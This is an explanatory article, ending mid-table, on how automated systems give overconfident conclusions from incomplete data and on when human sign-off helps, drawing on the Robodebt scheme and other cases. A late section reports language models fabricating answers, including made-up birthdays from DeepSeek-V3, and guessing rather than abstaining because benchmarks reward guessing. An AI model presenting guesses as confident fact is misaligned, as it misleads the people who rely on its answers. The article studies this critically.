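# Overconfident machine conclusions from incomplete data, and when a person should sign off

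## Confidence, incomplete data and human sign-off

Organisations increasingly use statistical systems to conclude, for example, that a claimant owes money, a scan shows a tumour or a child is at risk. These systems can assign a high probability to a conclusion even when they lack the one fact that would overturn it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), counts benefit eligibility, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit among the matters where institutions now rely on automation. Many of these decisions are high-stakes, meaning that an error seriously harms someone and is hard to undo.

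A common safeguard is human sign-off, a rule that a system's conclusion takes effect only after a person approves it. This person, the reviewer, may approve, change or reject the conclusion, and changing or rejecting it is called an override. How well sign-off protects people depends a good deal on what the reviewer can find out that the system could not.

### From recorded facts to a score

The example throughout is an invented benefits agency that wants to find claims it has overpaid. For each claim, it holds a record of the income the claimant declared, the household, and the wages that employers reported. It also holds several thousand old claims that its investigators have already settled as overpaid or not. The agency's developers use these to build a model, a computer program that takes in a record and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The model contains many adjustable quantities,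 called weights. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit the settled claims reasonably well. Inference comes after training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as generating outputs from a given input by applying what the model learnt in training. Here the input is a claim that nobody has settled yet.

A score of 0.9 means the model estimates a 90% probability that the agency overpaid. The agency picks a cut-off, and every claim that scores above it is flagged. The score is based only on what is in the record, so a payslip that only the claimant has doesn't affect it.

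A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works from text and answers in sentences. A caseworker might give it a claimant's entire file and ask whether the agency overpaid. The answer may state a percentage or only imply one with a word such as "clearly". Inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Some automated decisions involve no learning. The EDPS includes systems that follow predefined rules, and a rule that prints "overpaid" without a number implies near certainty.

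### What a confidence of 90% means

A system's confidence is the probability, stated or implied by the system, that its conclusion is correct. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) defines it in nearly the same way, as the probability that a prediction matches the truth. For a yes-or-no question, one number is enough, since a 90% probability of overpayment means a 10% probability of no overpayment. When there are several possible answers, the system divides its probability among them, and its confidence is the share given to the most likely one.

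All of a system's suggestions can be wrong, not just the top one. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues showed 201 people 32 photographs of plants and animals, each with five labels that an image-recognition model had ranked by probability. The model's first label was right for 19 of the photographs. For 5 others, none of the five labels was right, so the researchers added the correct one as a sixth option. Someone choosing only from the model's suggestions could not have got those 5 right, whatever percentages appeared beside the labels.

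A single case cannot show whether a confidence of 90% was right, because the agency either overpaid that claimant or did not. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates this with two cases that both carry a probability of 0.7. The probability is off by 0.3 in the case where the predicted outcome occurs, and by 0.7 in the case where it does not. Only a probability of exactly 0 or 1 can match a single outcome. The comparison becomes meaningful over a set of cases. If ten conclusions each carry a confidence of 0.7 and seven are right, the system is perfectly calibrated on those ten.

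Conclusions are calibrated when confidence matches accuracy, so that 90% of those given 90% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy over a set of cases. Lane counts 82 major metrics for the quality of a system's probabilities, and testing a model requires some of them, but subtracting accuracy from average confidence is enough here. This calculation works for both people and machines. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues used it to score the people in their experiment. Before participants saw the model's ranking, they were right 36% of the time and their average confidence was 43%, so they were overconfident by 7 percentage points.

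Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right only 60% of the time is well calibrated if it reports 60% confidence. An agency might still refuse to send repayment demands based on the model's conclusions, but it would know how often they were likely to be wrong.

### Two ways for data to be incomplete

Data are incomplete when they lack facts that would change the conclusion. In the agency's case, a blank telephone number field does not make the data incomplete, because filling it in would not change the conclusion.

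Sometimes the fact is missing from one person's record. Suppose a claimant leaves her job in May and her employer never reports the leaving date. Her record, which may have been accurate in April, still shows a wage. She declares none, so her score rises as if she were hiding income. The EDPS describes a similar situation, in which an automated eligibility check encounters income records that conflict with the claimant's declaration, or hardship that no document shows. It recommends that the system alert a person to such cases and, where necessary, hand them over. It also warns against assuming that this will happen, since a system may detect high uncertainty and still continue if its designers gave it no mechanism for handing the case over.

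In other situations, the record is complete but the system's training data include few or no cases of the same kind. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The truck was visible, but the training data had few examples of such unusual light and obstacles. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem "out-of-distribution failure", meaning that a model fails on inputs, environments or tasks that were absent from its training.

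The benefits equivalent might be seasonal fruit pickers who are paid in a few large sums. If almost all of the agency's settled claims come from people on monthly salaries, the model has few similar cases to learn from when it assesses a picker, however accurate the picker's record is. Scarce data also doesn't necessarily make a model's predictions more cautious. In the simulations in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), predicted probabilities became more inflated as one of two answers became rarer in the training data. Those simulations concern rare answers rather than rare kinds of claimant, so they are only suggestive here.

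The two shortages need different remedies. A caseworker can ring the employer and learn the leaving date, which is outside information, meaning a relevant fact that a reviewer can obtain and the system did not have. Ringing the fruit picker's employer would only confirm that the record is correct. To do better on pickers' claims, the agency needs to gather more settled claims from pickers, use a reviewer who understands seasonal pay, or not use the model for such claims. A claim can have both shortages at once.

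### Three jobs for a person

A person can oversee a system like this one in different ways. She can approve each decision before it takes effect, or watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong. She can also set the rules in advance and audit the results afterwards, without intervening in individual decisions.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approving from watching by what happens if the person does nothing. Where her approval is mandatory, nothing takes effect without it, and they compare her to a gate. Where she only watches, the process runs by default and she resembles a switch. The two are adjacent on an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. For Baum and Laux, that small step changes the person's role in kind. If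 the caseworker at the invented agency were off sick for a fortnight, no demands for repayment would go out under a system that needed her approval for each one, but they would all go out under a system that sent each one after ten days unless she stopped it.

Baum and Laux treat advance rule-setting and periodic review as separate modes, since one shapes decisions before the system makes them and the other comes too late for decisions already in force. They can be grouped together here because both govern the process as a whole. For example, a manager might rule that no claim under a certain sum may lead to a letter, and check a sample of last quarter's letters. She may well improve next quarter's decisions, but she will not catch a mistake made this morning before it reaches the claimant.

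"Human in the loop" is used for all three jobs, so it is a poor guide to what the person actually does. Bengio and colleagues use it narrowly to mean that people review and approve actions before the system executes them, and the Spanish government portal datos.gob.es (2026) uses it in much the same way. Resaro's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, a vendor's glossary entry, applies it to review beforehand, live intervention and audit after the event. Some of the confusion comes from earlier uses of the term. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), current usage mixes meanings from aviation (a user who prevents harm), autonomous weapons (a person who authorises consequential actions) and machine learning (people whose responses are used for further training).

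The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines use three labels for human oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces their wording, which defines human-in-the-loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle and calls this "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Human-on-the-loop covers monitoring the system and intervening while it is being designed. Human-in-command, as the law firm Pinsent Masons summarizes it, means overseeing the system's activity as a whole and deciding when, if ever, to use it. These boundaries do not quite match those of Baum and Laux, and a capability to intervene is weaker than a duty to approve. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) say they would rather drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. They find the typical definition too vague to mean much in practice,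 and they advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it.

Mandatory sign-off fixes the reviewer's place in the process but does not ensure that she examines anything. She may simply follow the system's output despite contrary evidence available to her, a tendency known as automation bias. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) even says that routine approval provides no oversight at all.

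### Six hundred flagged claims

In this invented example, the agency's model flags 600 claims as overpaid, each with 90% confidence. It is right about 270 of the 300 claims with complete employer records, but only 90 of the 300 with incomplete records.

| Employer records | Flags | Confidence | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 300 | 90% | 270 | 30 | 90% | 0 points |
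| Incomplete | 300 | 90% | 90 | 210 | 30% | 60 points |
| All | 600 | 90% | 360 | 240 | 60% | 30 points |

Of the 600 flags, 360 (60%) are correct, and the agency wrongly accuses the other 240 people. Of those 240, 210 have incomplete employer records. The model is perfectly calibrated on claims with complete records, so an auditor who tested it only on those claims would find no problem.

The caseworker who has to sign off the flags sees 90% on every one, so she cannot use confidence to decide which to check first. Suppose the agency noticed the overall result and had the model report 60% for each flag instead. The model would then be perfectly calibrated over the 600 claims, but its figure would be 30 points too low for the complete records and 30 points too high for the incomplete ones. The caseworker still could not tell which letters to hold back. Lane notes that overconfidence in one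 group and underconfidence in another can cancel out and make a system look well calibrated.

The employers could have told the two groups apart if anyone had phoned them. Many of the claimants could have too, if they had been given the chance to produce a payslip or a leaving letter before the demand went out. The agency might even have been able to do it from its own database, without phoning anyone, if the database had a field showing which months each employer had reported.

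## Finding out what the data leave out

Someone at the invented agency would have had to think of checking the employer records, because a model's confidence does not reveal such a gap (the next section explains why). But facts tend to go missing in a few well-known ways, and most of these leave traces that anyone with database access can find with fairly simple counts.

### Blanks that become numbers

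When a wage report doesn't arrive, the wage field should hold a marker that means "unknown". Because the calculation needs a number, a hurried programmer may store a zero or the last known wage instead. Nobody looking at the database can then tell a claimant who earned nothing from one whose employer reported late.

The journalist Kashmir Hill described an odd case in 2016. MaxMind, a company that matches internet addresses to places, knew only that certain addresses were somewhere in the United States, so it gave them a default position near the middle of the country. That position fell on a farm in Kansas. Hill found more than 600 million addresses attached to it, and for years police officers and federal agents had turned up at the farm looking for fraudsters and runaway children. The default coordinates looked as exact as real ones. (A fault that put wrong inputs into a child-welfare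 score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comes up in "Measuring whether a reviewer improves the decisions".)

The choice of default matters a great deal. Suppose a claim lacks the date on which the claimant left her job. If she was still working, the probability that the agency overpaid her is 0.9. If she had left, it is 0.1. Both are equally likely, as far as the agency knows. The right answer without the date weights each probability by its chance:

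0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A program that carries the old wage forward treats her as still working and reports a confidence of 0.9. It would be right in about 50 of 100 claims like hers, so it is overconfident by about 40 percentage points.

Assuming equal chances may be too generous to the agency. Employers often stop sending reports because the employee has left. If four out of five claimants with a missing date had left, the right answer would drop to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. So it helps to know why a value is missing as well as how often.

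An analyst can find default values by counting how many records hold each value and looking for unusually common ones, such as thousands of zeros or thousands of people born on 1 January. The developers can say what the program enters when a source sends nothing. The analyst can then rerun the model on some real records, trying each plausible value in the suspect field. If the output varies between 0.1 and 0.9, a caseworker needs the true value before she acts.

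### An average in place of detail

A correct total can leave out a fact that matters, such as when income was earned. Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully declaring no earnings. Her employer reports 13,000 dollars for the year. An agency that divides this by 26 assigns her 500 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

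| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 | $13,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $500 | $500 | $13,000 |
| Error | –$500 | +$500 | $0 |

Averaging makes it look as if she failed to declare 6,500 dollars of income in the fortnights when she was on benefit. Suppose a simplified rule cuts her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 150 in a fortnight. An income of 500 dollars would then reduce each payment by 175 dollars, so the agency would claim 13 × 175 = 2,275 dollars from her, although she owed nothing.

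An auditor who compared yearly totals would find no error. Income averaging gives the right answer only for people whose pay is steady. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for Australia's Robodebt inquiry, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady pay is unlikely for people outside standard full-time work. Averaging is especially likely to be wrong for students, because their academic year straddles two tax years.

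Comparing the period each figure covers with the period the decision depends on shows whether detail is missing. For example, a database of annual income lacks the detail needed to calculate a benefit that depends on fortnightly income. Warning signs include identical amounts in every fortnight and employment dates that always match the first and last days of the tax year. Payslips from a small random sample of people will then show how large the errors are.

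### Robodebt

Australia's government raised debts against several hundred thousand people in a scheme built on this kind of averaging. The scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, ran from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019. Services Australia, the agency now responsible for welfare payments, calls it the Income Compliance Program. A royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported on it in July 2023.

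*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), from the law blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the commission's overview, which describes the method. The Department of Human Services used a computer to compare the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that recipients had declared. It started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Where the figures differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the entire year. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

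The department had compared the same records for years, but before Robodebt a mismatch started an inquiry. Compliance officers investigated about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific pay information. Robodebt's savings depended on removing most of this work. Recipients instead had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

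According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. That is fair, but adding people back would not have been enough. The department ran a manual version in 2015 that, according to barnoldlaw's copy of the overview, also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. A clerk who divides 13,000 dollars by 26 gets the same 500 dollars as a computer. The earlier compliance officers did better because they could get outside information, especially from employers.

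A missing reply was also missing data, and the department treated it as evidence of a debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Many letters went to old addresses, or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some of them had replied and confirmed the annual pay on the screen because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it. The software also had faults, including one that sometimes deleted income a person had already declared.

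The missing detail was legally decisive because entitlement depended on what a recipient actually earned in each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services raised concerns that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way income was assessed would not change. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In November of that year, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, according to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020, it decided to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

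The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four did not engage in corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission announced in March 2026 that one official had intentionally misled Social Services staff preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. So people inside government knew about the defect, and two of the checks that might have stopped it relied on misleading information.

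A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia, however, refers to more than 500,000 victims, and TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* gives A$1.76 billion as the sum recovered, though that seems to be the sum demanded.

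In 2020 the government settled a class action on behalf of some 400,000 people. According to TRT World, the settlement included more than A$720 million for unlawfully claimed debts, A$400 million for unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation. The claimants appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (SBS News, 2026) reports that the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants are to share A$475 million of it. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the wider package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion.

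Payments are due before the end of 2026, and the government plans to exempt them from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that funded the class action took a dispute over the payout to the appeals court in August.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

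A model learns from cases with known outcomes, and earlier decisions often determine which outcomes are known. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have fled if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

The missing outcomes can make a risky group look safe. For example, judges might release young men with a certain record only when relatives come to court to vouch for them, and nearly all of those released might return for trial. If the database shows each man's record and whether he returned, but not whether relatives vouched for him, a model trained on it would rate every young man with that record as low risk. If the court then used those ratings to release them all, many more might fail to return.

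Lakkaraju and colleagues' test for this, which they call contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, and out of every 100 defendants a lenient judge releases 90 while a strict one releases 70. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 that the model scores as riskiest. She then counts how many of the remaining 70 failed to appear or committed a crime, and compares that with the count for the 70 the strict judge released. She doesn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. However, the test doesn't cover the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed, and it is unreliable if the two judges receive different kinds of case.

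*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) applied this kind of comparison to several hundred thousand New York City bail cases. In its simulations, releasing people according to a model's predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The simulations do not show what judges would do if they were given the model's scores. But the judges' decisions were worse on the whole even though they could see the defendants and the model could not, which is a reason not to assume that a gap in the data always favours the person.

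The benefits agency has the same problem, because it knows the truth only about claims that investigators chose to open. The 20,000 files Australia reviewed each year were the ones that looked worst. The royal commission's overview criticises the notion that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies must mean matching debts. The files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money. An agency can find out what it is missing by counting the share of cases with a known outcome and then investigating a small random sample of claims that nobody suspected.

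### A stand-in for the thing that matters

When the fact an organisation cares about is hard to record, the organisation sometimes records a related one instead, known as a proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a proxy for need.

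Sick people tend to cost more, but Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the score at which patients were automatically put forward for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. Race was not among the software's inputs, so excluding it could not have fixed the disparity.

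The program predicted cost, its stand-in for illness, about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared its predictions with recorded costs would have found it well calibrated. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they also had laboratory results and diagnoses, and could compare how ill people with the same score really were. Other auditors should likewise get a more direct measure of what matters, even if only for a sample, and compare groups at the same score.

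The benefits agency's label "settled as overpaid" is also a proxy. It records what an investigator decided, so a claimant who was too ill or frightened to object is recorded the same way as one who owed the money. A model trained on Robodebt's debts would have learned the averaging error as the correct answer.

### People and practices that have changed

A model's training data may be complete and accurate but no longer resemble the cases it is used on. Epic Systems supplies many American hospitals with electronic health records and a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched this model off in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients at the hospital, and the model was producing spurious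 alerts.

The model had done poorly there even before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the hospital in 2018 and 2019. It scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 63% of the time. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%, and chance would give 50%. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. A different population cannot explain the whole drop from Epic's reported figures, because Epic had also defined sepsis differently.

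Epic has since revised the model. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, reducing the model's reliance on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. An antibiotic order usually means that a doctor already suspects infection, so a model that relies on it may add little to what the doctor already knows. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found this problem in Michigan's data from the original version. When they excluded scores produced after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion, the model did about as well as chance. A hospital that uses the revised version can't judge it from these studies and has to test it on its own recent patients.

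A benefits model can go out of date when, for example, the law changes the income limit, a large employer switches to weekly pay or a new claim form words a question differently. The agency can plot each input and the number of flags by month and look for jumps. It should also keep a dated list of changes to its rules and forms to help match each jump to its cause.

### Right about the group, wrong about the person

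Suppose the agency has fixed all of these faults. It overpaid 90 of 100 claimants with identical records, and the model gives each of the 100 a 0.9 probability of having been overpaid. That probability is correct but can still be a poor reason to demand money from any one of them.

One problem is that the figure describes a group, and who is in the group depends on which fields the database includes. In the earlier example, 60% of the 600 flags were right, but only 30% of the flags on people with incomplete employer records were. A flagged woman with an incomplete record belongs to both groups, so both rates are correct averages for people like her. If the agency added a field for seasonal work, she might belong to a third group with yet another rate. These rates don't depend on whether she herself was working in May, so checking that takes evidence about her, such as a payslip.

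The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a similar point in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In his example, a thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator with only those totals as evidence. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, which would seem to be enough for a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities. Yet most people feel that he should not lose. The organisers could use the same evidence to win against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

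There is a serious case for acting on a group average, especially where nobody can get better evidence or where little depends on the result. All evidence is uncertain, an eyewitness may be less reliable than a good statistic, and refusing to act on a probability of 0.99 leaves many real overpayments uncorrected. Insurers set prices by group averages every day. But the case is weak where a phone call would settle the matter. If the agency could have separated the 10 wrongly accused claimants from the other 90 by calling their employers, and chose not to, it accused people who owed nothing to save itself a few calls.

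A probability of 0.9 is a good reason for an agency to call this claimant's employer before someone else's. Australian compliance officers used discrepancies in roughly this way before 2015. But to demand repayment, the agency needs a fact about that claimant. If no one can get that fact, perhaps because the employer closed years ago, the agency has to decide whether the average is good enough for that penalty. Australian law had already ruled out using averages, because it tied benefits to actual fortnightly income.

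### Questions to ask of any dataset

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that departments document the assumptions and data sources behind compliance measures. It also wants agencies to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Someone who has to judge a dataset can start by asking for that documentation, and for answers to these questions:

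- Which fact, if we had it, would most often reverse the conclusion? Who has it, and what would it take to get it?
- What does the program store in each field when the source sends nothing, and how many records hold that value?
- Why do values go missing, and whose records have the most gaps?
- What happens if the person does not reply, and how do we know that our letter reached her?
- What period does each figure cover? Does the decision depend on a shorter one?
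- Has anyone compared a random sample of records with the original documents?
- For what share of past cases do we know the outcome, and who chose those cases?
- What did somebody actually observe before recording that outcome? If it stands in for something else, do people with the same score differ on a more direct measure?
- When and where did the training cases arise, and which laws, forms, employers or kinds of claimant have changed since?

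## Why a model stays confident when information is missing

The invented agency's model assigned 90% confidence to each of its 600 flags, although half of them came from incomplete employer records. A gap can lower a model's confidence, but only if the developers mark it and the training data includes cases with similar gaps and known outcomes. If a programmer has filled the gap with an old wage, the model processes the record like any other and doesn't correct for the substitution when it calculates a probability. Some of the training that language models go through makes overconfidence worse.

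### Sharing out 100%

A classifier is a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. It first computes a raw output for each answer, which can be any number, and then usually converts these outputs into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the raw output for answer i, n is the number of answers, and exp(z) means 2.718 raised to the power z. The results are always positive and add up to 1.

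Suppose a model's raw outputs for a claim are 2 for "overpaid" and 0 for "not overpaid". Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of overpayment is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. If both outputs double, to 4 and 0, the probability rises to 54.6 / 55.6, or 98%, even though no new evidence, such as a payslip, has been added.

Training tends to make the model's outputs bigger. It usually reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. For a claim that investigators settled as overpaid, this quantity is 0.13 if the model gives "overpaid" a probability of 88%, and 0.02 if it gives 98%. So even when a model already gets nearly all its training claims right, training can still lower this quantity by making the outputs bigger.

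The agency's model divides 100% between the two answers on its list, which doesn't include "neither" or "not enough information". Softmax also uses only the difference between the two outputs, so –8 and –10 give the same 88% as 2 and 0. Even if two low outputs were a sign that the record fitted neither answer well, the percentages wouldn't show it.

A classifier can still indicate doubt by giving each of the two answers a probability of 50%. The developers could also add "cannot tell" as a third answer, but the model would need training examples of it. The agency has none, because its investigators had to choose one of the two answers for every old claim.

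### Records unlike any in the training data

A classifier should report especially low confidence when a record is unlike any in its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common kind of classifier does roughly the opposite. The proof concerns neural networks whose units pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw outputs change linearly with the input.

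If someone keeps scaling up an input, it eventually enters a last region and stays there. In that region, each raw output rises or falls at a constant rate. Unless two answers have exactly the same rate, the gap between the leading answer and the rest grows without limit, and the probability that softmax assigns to the leading answer approaches 100%.

For example, suppose the gap between the two outputs equals half the unexplained income, measured in thousands of dollars. Unexplained income of $4,000 gives a gap of 2 and a confidence of 88%. If a clerk mistypes it as $40,000, the gap becomes 20 and the confidence rises to 99.9999998%, even if no settled claim ever came near that sum.

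The result applies only to inputs that can grow indefinitely. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), real inputs often can't, which rules out arbitrarily high confidence. A pixel, for instance, has a maximum brightness. Decision-tree models, which are popular for records like the agency's, also don't extrapolate in a straight line. For images, Hein and colleagues also developed a training method that lowered confidence far from the training data without hurting performance on the original task.

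More importantly for the agency, a record can look normal even when a fact is missing. The claimant who left her job in May has an ordinary wage in an ordinary field. A detector of unusual inputs might catch the mistyped $40,000, but nothing in her claim would trigger it.

### Chance and ignorance

A probability of 50% can mean two things. A caseworker predicting whether a claimant will find work within three months might know everything that anyone could know today and still say 50%. She might also say 50% when asked whether another claimant left a job in May, because nobody has told her, although the employer could answer at once. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric in technical papers, comes from chance in the world, and the second, called epistemic, comes from ignorance.

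A single probability can't show which kind is meant, because both appear as 0.5. One way to get more information is to train several models on the same data, starting from different random weights, and compare their outputs. This is an ensemble. Suppose the agency trains ten models and runs them on two claims:

| | Outputs of the ten models | Average | Total variance | Average variance within each model | Variance between models |
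|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | all 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Claim B | five at 0.9, five at 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p × (1 – p), which is 0.25 for both claims. For claim A, all of the variance lies within the models, each of which gives even odds. For claim B, most of it comes from differences between the models, which fit the training data about equally well but give different probabilities for this claim. Claims from the seasonal fruit pickers might resemble claim B, and training on more settled claims from pickers would probably bring the ten models' predictions closer together.

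Bayesian methods do something similar. They assign a probability to each possible set of weights rather than choosing one, update these probabilities using the training data, and average the predictions. Where the data leave the weights uncertain, the predictions spread out. Developers can't do this exactly for a large network, so they use approximations.

Both methods measure uncertainty about the model's weights, not uncertainty caused by a missing leaving date. Suppose the settled claims show that 90% of people with a reported wage and no declared income had been overpaid. All ten models learn this and give the woman who left her job in May a 0.9 probability of having been overpaid, so the spread between their predictions is zero. Ensembles can also agree because their members share a design and training data, and so make the same mistake on an unfamiliar case.

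The technical terms can mislead here. More training cases with the same fields wouldn't reveal her leaving date, so a developer would class the uncertainty about it as aleatoric, as if it were chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar link when it discusses a user who asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles. The user could have supplied the missing context. So when a vendor reports low epistemic uncertainty, the agency should take it to mean that more training data would change little, though a telephone call to get the missing fact might still change the conclusion completely.

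### Why language models guess

Training is another reason language models sound sure. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model to predict each next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that this produces false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true.

Birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn, are the main example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and three co-authors. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

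The proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A pretrained model makes false statements at least about twice as often as it would misjudge validity, provided that it is well calibrated in a weak sense and that wrong answers far outnumber right ones. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the share seen only once in the training text gives an approximate minimum for the error rate, because it indicates how many other facts the text missed altogether. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Similarly, *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about a concept the rarer it is in their training text, which makes an obscure benefit rule a riskier subject than a famous one.

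Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests of language models score abstention (declining to give a conclusion) the same as a mistake. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit at best. When abstaining is scored like a mistake, guessing can only improve a model's score, so developers who want high scores have a reason to prefer models that guess.

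*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had a slightly higher share of right answers, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

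Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 – (1 – p) × L

Answering pays when this is more than 0. Now choose a threshold t and set the penalty L at t / (1 – t). Multiplying the expected score by (1 – t), which is positive, gives

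p × (1 – t) – (1 – p) × t = p – t

So answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, evidently an error, and the 2026 paper gives 3.) The table shows the expected score for answering under three penalties.

| Probability of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
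|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | –1.80 | –6.00 |
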